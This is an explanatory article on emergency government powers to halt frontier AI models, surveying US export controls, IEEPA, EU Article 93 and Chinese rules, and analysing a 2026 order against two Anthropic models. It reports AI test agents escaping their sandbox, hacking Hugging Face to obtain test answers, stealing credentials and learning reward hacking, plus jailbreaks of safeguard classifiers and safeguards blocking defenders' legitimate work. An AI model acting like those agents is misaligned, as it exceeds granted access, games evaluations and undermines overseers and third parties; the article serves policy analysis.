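# Emergency powers to halt frontier AI, and checks against their abuse

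## What an emergency halt is and the two ways it can go wrong

An emergency halt power is a government's legal authority to stop the training or use of an AI model immediately, before the hearing or court case that would normally come first. Officials use this power by issuing a binding instruction called a halt order. Such orders concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The idea became a practical matter in 2026, when a US government order took two Anthropic models offline in June and models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers in July.

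The argument for the power is that an AI system can do a lot of damage in the days or weeks that an ordinary legal process takes. The argument against it is that an official who can shut down a company's main product overnight can also do so to punish the company or help a rival, or can neglect to lift the order.

### From training run to release

A frontier model starts with a training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The run adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful text or code. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. After the first and longest phase of training, developers refine the model in what is called post-training. Their improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific review.

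One form of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, often by running commands on a computer, and a scoring program rewards successful attempts. So a model can act on computer systems during training, and it can learn bad habits from the scoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) increasingly learned to exploit flaws in their surroundings when the proper tools did not work. The scoring sometimes rewarded them for it.

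A halt order at this stage would require the developer to stop the computation. This is feasible because developers save copies of the weights as they go, so a stopped run can usually resume, and the main losses are time and idle chips. In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to a company statement that Constellation Research quoted. But the company still has the saved weights after a run stops, and it can keep using the half-finished model unless the order also covers that use.

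Before release, staff test the model and use it inside the company, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders see little of this stage, and it is not obviously safer than what comes later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's tests had not caught these failures, and it paused access to the model. The following month, OpenAI wrote that it had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and reinforcement learning runs of frontier models because it considered those the highest-risk work. A halt order at this stage would end the tests, cut off staff access and stop any automated agents that run on the model. Several large developers have agreed to show new models to US authorities before release, but DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue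 AI models* (2026) points out that this arrangement is voluntary and would not stop a model that is still in testing.

Deployment is when a company makes the model available for use. Most leading American developers keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. A halt order requires such a company to shut off the service for every customer at once. The company does this by disabling or throttling a number of technical processes, since there is no physical switch. Other developers publish the weights, and a halt order to them comes too late because copies are already running on other people's machines.

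### Not a pause on AI

An emergency halt applies to one model and one danger, and it takes effect immediately. Much of the public argument in 2026 was instead about a general pause or a planned slowing of AI progress across all companies. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported in July. Anthropic had written in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported this alongside OpenAI's position that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

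A general pause responds to evidence that models are improving faster than anyone can make them safe. It has no single culprit and doesn't have to begin at a particular hour, so there is time for hearings, legislation and negotiation with other countries. Its stakes are also much larger, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. A lack of time can justify skipping the usual procedure only for an emergency halt. If officials used a string of emergency orders to bring about a general pause, they would be skipping that procedure for a decision that leaves time for it.

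Companies also stop work voluntarily, as OpenAI did in August. Anthropic at first argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it paused some training too two weeks later. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, and a halt order is for cases where a company disagrees about the danger and does not begin one.

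### The Hugging Face incident

The event that most shaped the debate took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. For the test, it had turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the models had escaped it and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. The other, which Axios names as the main driver of the intrusion, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated.

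The intruding agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that they reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that the company found no tampering with its public models. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its intrusion-monitoring tool. Part of the OpenAI break-in happened on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its servers. No injuries have been reported. Still, Hugging Face described an attack that an AI agent system had driven from end to end, five months after the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found, in Inside Privacy's summary, that AI systems were not yet carrying out cyberattacks fully on their own.

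The attack ran through a weekend and, according to The Decoder, involved roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour. The best argument for speed from this incident is that a court that gave each side a week to file its papers would have ruled long after the attack ended.

The Hugging Face attack is a weaker argument for a government halt power than it looks, though, because nobody knew whom to order. Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that it could not tell which model was behind the attack. The Decoder reports that at least a week passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI realising that its own models were responsible. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. Its July statement says its own security team discovered the activity. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a complaint in which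 California's attorney general alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. In both versions, Hugging Face had contained the intrusion before the two companies spoke. A power to halt within an hour would have been very little use that weekend. It might have helped on 19 July if somebody had traced the attack to OpenAI by then.

Within two days of OpenAI announcing the incident, two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. California sued OpenAI in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in tests.

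### A missed danger and a needless halt

Whoever holds a halt power can fail to stop a dangerous model, or can stop a harmless one.

OpenAI's staff made the first mistake on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, responders traced it to agents communicating through an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has since conceded that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. A company that runs many tests sees many odd things, most of which come to nothing, so it is easy to judge the decision too harshly in hindsight.

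Halting a harmless model does less visible damage, spread across everyone who was using it. Hugging Face experienced this on a small scale during the attack. Its engineers first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked their requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, and ran it on their own machines. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A halt order against a widely used model would cut off all its customers at once, and some of them would be fending off attacks. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, goes further and dismisses the scenarios behind a mandatory switch as science fiction.

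A government can also make both mistakes with a single order. If a government had halted only GPT-5.6 Sol, the name the public knew, in July, it would have left the prototype running while cutting off ordinary users, whose version still had its safeguards.

Whether to order a halt depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each error would do. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the harm a halt would prevent if it is, and *C* the harm a halt would do if it is not. A halt is justified when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently when *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *D*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a needless halt does 1 unit of harm a day and that halting a dangerous model would prevent 50 units. The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%, for a one-day halt and 30/80, or 37.5%, for a thirty-day halt. Weak evidence can therefore justify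 a short halt but not one that lasts a month.

An official who may order a halt on a 2% chance of danger will be wrong most of the time even in good faith, so an official in bad faith can pass off abuse as an honest error. The trigger, meaning the finding or event that the law requires before anyone may issue a halt order, has to be loose enough to catch real dangers early, but loosening it makes the power easier to misuse. Ryoji Morii, a company founder quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off*, sees a similar dilemma in choosing who decides, because too small a group can abuse the authority, while requiring too many people to agree makes it useless when it is needed.

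### Three kinds of abuse

Pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. For example, an official might announce that a model has a security flaw when the real aim is to force its developer into a contract or to clear the market for a competitor. The flaw may be trivial or nonexistent. A small chance of catastrophe is easy to assert and hard to disprove, particularly if the evidence is secret.

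Retaliation means using the order to punish a company for something it has said or refused to do. It often comes with a pretext, but it doesn't need one, because the danger can be real. The sign of retaliation is that the government left other companies with the same problem alone. OpenAI made this kind of complaint about California's lawsuit. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That alone doesn't show a bad motive, since the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing, and OpenAI's models did the most conspicuous damage. But a company under a halt order would make the same complaint, and somebody would have to be in a position to judge it.

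An emergency that does not end can begin with a proper order that stays in force after the developer has fixed the flaw. This can happen without malice, because an official who lifts a halt takes the blame if something then goes wrong but is seldom blamed for leaving it in place. The usual remedies make emergency measures lapse by default. Under a sunset, an order or power lapses on a set date unless someone renews it. Under legislative confirmation, an emergency measure lapses unless the legislature votes to keep it.

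### Checking before and checking after

Suppose a city inspector thinks a restaurant kitchen is making people ill. Under prior review, the inspector must first persuade a judge, and the restaurant stays open until the judge rules. If the inspector is right, more people fall ill in the meantime. Under after-the-fact review, the inspector closes the restaurant immediately and a judge hears the owner a few days later. If the inspector was mistaken, or has a grudge against the owner, the restaurant loses several nights' income before anyone independent looks at the evidence.

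The California lawsuit follows the slower pattern. The state filed it almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and OpenAI does not have to meet the state's demands until a judge orders it to. OpenAI's own rules now follow the faster pattern. On 27 June, the test continued unless someone decided to stop it, but Fortune (2026) reported that procedures the company announced in August make a pause the default after an alarm. An automated monitor must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and if staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or test at once.

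A company has little reason to abuse such a rule when applying it to itself, but a government might have plenty when applying one to a company it dislikes. Prior review would catch some of those abuses before they did any harm, but it delays the halt when speed may matter most. Other checks need not cause delay, because a legislature can define the trigger years in advance and a sunset clause takes effect after the danger has passed. The question is which of these checks, alone or together, can limit pretext, retaliation and endless emergencies without delaying an urgent halt.

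## Powers governments can already use to stop a model

Congress has never passed a law specifically for halting AI models. A US official who wanted to stop one immediately would have to rely on statutes about exports, foreign emergencies or military supply. The European Union has a power written for AI models, but it takes longer to use. China can suspend AI services under rules that cover far more than safety.

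### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the US Commerce Department to require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Foreign persons include engineers on temporary work visas but not permanent residents.

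BIS normally creates a new control by publishing a regulation, which can take months. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to get a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that a regulation would need, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce does not publish these letters, but has sent them fairly regularly to control shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 was the first to target an AI model.

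Officials have to establish very little before sending such a letter. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the June letter. A section of the 2018 Act permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation applies when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia. On either ground, officials can act before anyone has suffered harm and without an outside expert's agreement.

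According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that these letters also require no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A company that wilfully ignores a licence requirement commits a crime, and the 2018 Act shields export-control decisions from most ordinary court review.

The letter is fast but poorly suited to stopping a dangerous model, because an export control restricts who may have an item, whether or not the item is safe to run. A developer could obey the letter in full and go on serving its American customers. The letter causes a complete halt only if the developer cannot tell foreign users from the rest and has to cut off everyone. That may change, as HSF Kramer, another law firm, notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship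 and nationality. Once developers can sort their customers, the same letter would leave a dangerous model running for every U.S. citizen and permanent resident.

Export controls are a worse fit for a training run, since nothing leaves the company. BIS could control the weights, which would lock out staff who are foreign persons. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most of the leading laboratories' engineers, because up to 70% of their technical staff are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents. The remaining staff could still continue the run, and Rozenshtein points out that the excluded researchers might include some who are needed to fix the problem.

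It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. BIS took the view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown says the industry still relies on these opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

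Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to the model itself, because a rival can send it huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule exempts the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with great effort. Rozenshtein offers Commerce a different argument, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it helped someone build a cyberweapon, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This supports restricting particular answers better than it supports banning a whole model, since most of a model's answers help nobody build anything dangerous.

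In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority today. The bill is decent evidence of that but not proof, because legislatures also pass laws to settle doubts about existing authority. Even if BIS does have the authority, the regulations exempt software that is already in wide circulation, so they would do little to stop a model whose weights anyone can download.

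BIS could use the same system more even-handedly by publishing a control that sets technical thresholds for the models that worry it. Mayer Brown suggests this would give all developers a common understanding of which models are covered. A published control would take longer to prepare than a private letter, but officials could do that work before an emergency. It would also be harder to aim at one company, because it would apply to every model above the thresholds.

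### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president can do all of this in a day, without a hearing.

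IEEPA has some advantages over export controls. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, which gives the government a precedent for cutting off remote computing. Executive Order 13873 also declared an emergency, still in effect, over foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology. The Harvard Law Review essay nevertheless judges IEEPA a weaker basis than export controls, partly because that order concerns technology coming into the country. IEEPA would suit a case in which foreign spies had stolen a model's weights, but an American model that escapes from an American company's test environment is hard to describe as a foreign threat.

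IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", a category that includes publications and films. A company or its customers would argue that a chatbot's answers qualify. They could cite rulings from 2020, in which federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block President Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok under IEEPA.

The Supreme Court set a further limit in February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the president's power under IEEPA to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling does not rule out a halt order, because IEEPA expressly mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions, and shutting off a service is much closer to that than collecting a tax is. But three of the six justices in the majority also said that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim a power of such economic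 importance. A developer ordered to shut down its main product would cite their reasoning in court.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly for making companies produce things. The president may require a company to fill government orders ahead of its other business, and may allocate materials, services and facilities, after finding that this is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. Neither power is meant for taking a dangerous product out of use. A lawyer might argue that the president could allocate a developer's chips to another purpose and so deprive a training run of them, but that would be a strange use of a supply statute, and the Act places extra conditions on controlling how materials circulate in the civilian market.

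The Act is more useful for finding out what companies are doing. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, under an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Officials cannot halt a run they don't know about, so a reporting duty like this might help more in an emergency than the Act's better-known powers over production. Most of the Act expires on set dates unless Congress renews it.

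### Voluntary vetting and the threat behind it

None of these statutes requires a developer to show the government a model before releasing it. The Trump administration has tried to arrange this by agreement. According to EY, it announced on 5 May 2026 that several developers would give the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early access to their models. Four weeks later the president signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a broader process.

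Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after classified tests of how well they can carry out or assist cyberattacks. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The 30-day window comes before even this limited release, although many accounts describe it as coming before public release.

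The order expressly creates no mandatory licence or preclearance, so a company can refuse to take part without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might not qualify.

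The order left the details to a framework that agencies had to design by 1 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went over a draft with developers on 4 August and that the White House had no plans to publish it. The White House finalised the framework that month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. As of mid-October, the public still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

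*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that this process is voluntary in name only. Its main example is OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI dropped its plan for an open launch and began with a limited preview at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reported roughly 20 approved partners. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI complied but said it did not believe such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

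Kessler's testimony is better evidence that OpenAI acted out of fear than the timing alone, which could also be explained by OpenAI's own reasons to stay on good terms with the government. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order's path, S&P Global reported. The order itself sets no penalty for a company that refuses, but Kessler, who can send an "is informed" letter, has said publicly that he might use his powers.

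Taking part in a government review does not protect a company from restrictions either. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, notes that the US and British governments had both reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release, and Commerce restricted it anyway. That could be reasonable if new evidence turned up after the review. But the arrangement lacks most of what makes a real licensing system bearable for companies, such as published criteria and a right to appeal refusals. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, worries that an administration that can block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions unrelated to safety. The Center for American Progress, which rarely agrees with such groups about regulation, shares this concern.

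The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is weaker still as a way to stop anything. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to four layers of oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

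- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and gives no official the power to order a halt. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A company that broke its commitments would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. The auditors could still help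 with emergency halts by spotting a danger that the company had missed or played down. However, the Accord's published terms have them report to the company's board and don't mention reports to the government.

### State laws

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, while New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in 2027. Graylin and Rosenwasser cover all three in their survey of American AI rules and mention no power to halt a model in any of them. The laws require large developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Illinois also requires independent audits. The usual penalty for a violation is a fine.

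A state can still ask a judge to restrain a company under its general laws, as California has done in its case against OpenAI, but an ordinary lawsuit is too slow for an emergency. The incident reports may prove more useful, since a state official who learns of a danger can tell someone with the power to act. However, SB 53 allows 15 days for most reports, so a report of an attack that lasts a weekend could arrive after the attack is over.

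### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to request that the developer of a general-purpose model meet its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

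The Commission usually begins by demanding documents. If these don't settle the matter, its AI Office can require access to the model and evaluate it. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert that a model may pose a serious risk across the EU. The Commission may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the highest-risk models offers to fix the problem during this dialogue, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case.

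Under the Act, the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has first raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The same article doesn't attach that condition to withdrawal or recall, the harshest measure, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". General principles of EU law require official measures to be proportionate, which would limit how far the Commission could exploit the looser wording, but a developer would have to rely on those principles and not on the article itself.

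The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. EU product-safety law, which the AI Act borrows here, lets the Commission act first when the matter is too urgent to wait. The Commission must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. On paper, this is a workable compromise between prior and after-the-fact review, and it is closer to an emergency halt power than anything in the American statutes.

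Article 93 applies only to models on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts research and development before a release. It probably would not have applied to the unreleased OpenAI prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. A developer could also comply by switching off its service in Europe while running the model everywhere else, which would do little to protect Europeans from a danger that spreads over the internet.

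The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser's survey. The Commission is not known to have used Article 93 to restrict or withdraw a model. Nobody yet knows whether the procedure would take days or months, or how readily the Commission would use the urgent exception against a large American company.

### China's power to suspend a service

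In China, a company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before offering a generative AI service to the public. Companies had completed this process for more than 700 large models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The regulator can later fine, suspend or blacklist a provider.

The power to suspend generative AI services comes from the Interim Measures, rules that took effect in August 2023. When no other law prescribes a penalty, regulators can warn a provider and order it to correct a violation by a deadline. They can order it to suspend the service if it refuses, or without waiting for a correction if the violation is serious. The rules set no maximum length for a suspension.

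Graylin and Rosenwasser take China's record as proof that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. Seven hundred filings suggest that the process is not holding back Chinese AI. They are weaker evidence that it catches dangerous models, because the assessment covers political content as well as technical risk. The same rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a regulator could suspend a chatbot for a joke about the leadership under the power it would use for a security flaw, and would hardly need to invent a safety reason. The rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so this power does not cover training runs or internal deployment in China.

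### The powers compared

| Power | Who acts | What they must find | What they can stop | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter (US) | Commerce Department | A national-security need or a risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Access by foreign persons | Immediate | Leaves American users and training alone; may not cover remote access |
| IEEPA (US) | President | An emergency with a largely foreign source | Dealings that involve a foreign interest | Within a day | Exempts informational materials; poor fit for a domestic accident |
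| Defense Production Act (US) | President | A national-defence need | Nothing directly | Days | Compels production |
| Executive Order 14409 and the Accord (US) | Federal agencies and the companies | No published standard for a halt | Nothing without the company's consent | Up to 30 days for a review | Depends on the threat of other powers |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State officials | A breach of a disclosure, reporting or audit duty | Nothing directly | Weeks or months | Fines, with no halt power |
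| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | European Commission | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Availability on the EU market | Ten working days' notice, or less if urgent | Largely misses training and internal deployment |
| Interim Measures (China) | Internet regulator and other agencies | A serious violation or a refusal to correct one | Services to the public in China | No fixed waiting period in serious cases | Very broad grounds, including political content |

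## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control letter covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order lasted eighteen days. The government and Anthropic gave incompatible accounts of the danger that prompted the order, and no court appears to have ruled on whether it was lawful.

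### From release to return

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier, the company had considered a model of this kind too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations.

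Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block a reply when a request looks harmful. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that a minor jailbreak would usually unlock only harmless material. Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total helping the company look for weaknesses. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although Anthropic warned at the launch that somebody probably would one day.

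Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's copy of the letter, quoted in News Times (2026). A customer that later sued the government says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

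Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. Americans lost access to Fable even though the order did not forbid them to use it. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Over the next two weeks the company reviewed the evidence with officials and trained a new classifier. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. Anthropic, quoted by Mayer Brown, described the organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that suitable safeguards were now in place but that he could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The restrictions on Fable did not change. Mythos, the version with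 fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted its users more than they trusted Fable's filters.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick publicly explained the decision by saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported, which is a much broader aim than repairing a flaw in a filter. Mythos 5 came back more slowly. HSF Kramer reports that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

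### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest early account of the government's side. As Rozenshtein relays it, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make Fable work as a cyberweapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Sacks's telling, Anthropic refused, putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government reluctantly turned to export controls.

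The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power. Anthropic has confirmed that the report came from Amazon's researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this, but he told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global, when Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing centre.

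Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known. According to Rozenshtein's summary of the company's position, the government had known about these vulnerabilities before Fable's release. Anthropic also said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

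Anthropic later tested this claim. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case in Amazon's report, Fable had also shown how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could do this too, including Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models.

These are Anthropic's own tests, and the company had an interest in the result. But they are specific enough for Commerce to repeat, and Commerce does not appear to have published a conflicting evaluation. Anthropic also says researchers at Commerce's testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If it has reported their view fairly, the evaluators Kessler pointed to do not support Sacks's description of a grave flaw. The tests cannot show how much further a determined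 attacker might have pushed the same technique. Officials had a reason to worry about that on 12 June, but on the evidence now public, Anthropic's account of the flaw is more convincing.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic refused to act. According to Axios's summary of the administration's account, the company failed to respond seriously. Anthropic did not say in either of its statements whether officials had asked for a fix before sending the letter. On 12 June it said the government had given it only verbal evidence, which suggests the two sides had talked but does not show when.

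In a letter dated 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns, whether they had asked for a voluntary pause, and whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The order was a last resort if Anthropic turned down that chance, but if Anthropic never got one, the government skipped the least disruptive step available. A few dated emails would probably show which happened.

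### Whether using a model means exporting it

Export controls on an AI model could apply to its weights, to certain dangerous answers, or to any use of the running model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers a control on the weights the easiest to defend because the weights are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving a foreign employee access to the weights is probably a release of technology. But a control on the weights would have applied only to the company's foreign staff, not to Fable's customers.

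The letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models by name. It did not single out any kind of answer or identify the controlled items that an answer might help someone build, though a control on dangerous answers would address the government's worry more directly. According to Mayer Brown, the letter's requirement would mark the first time that Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

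Commerce could therefore shut out foreign customers only under the broadest theory, which counts any remote use as an export. That theory also has the least support, given BIS's earlier opinions on cloud software. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented use of export law against merely using a model.

Even if Commerce is right that use can be an export, it still has to explain why it banned all foreign use and not just dangerous use. Rozenshtein says Commerce would have to justify the ban as preventive, arguing that Fable's filters were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreign users and that it therefore had to block all of those users. That argument depends on disputed facts. If the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic says, a blanket ban is much harder to defend.

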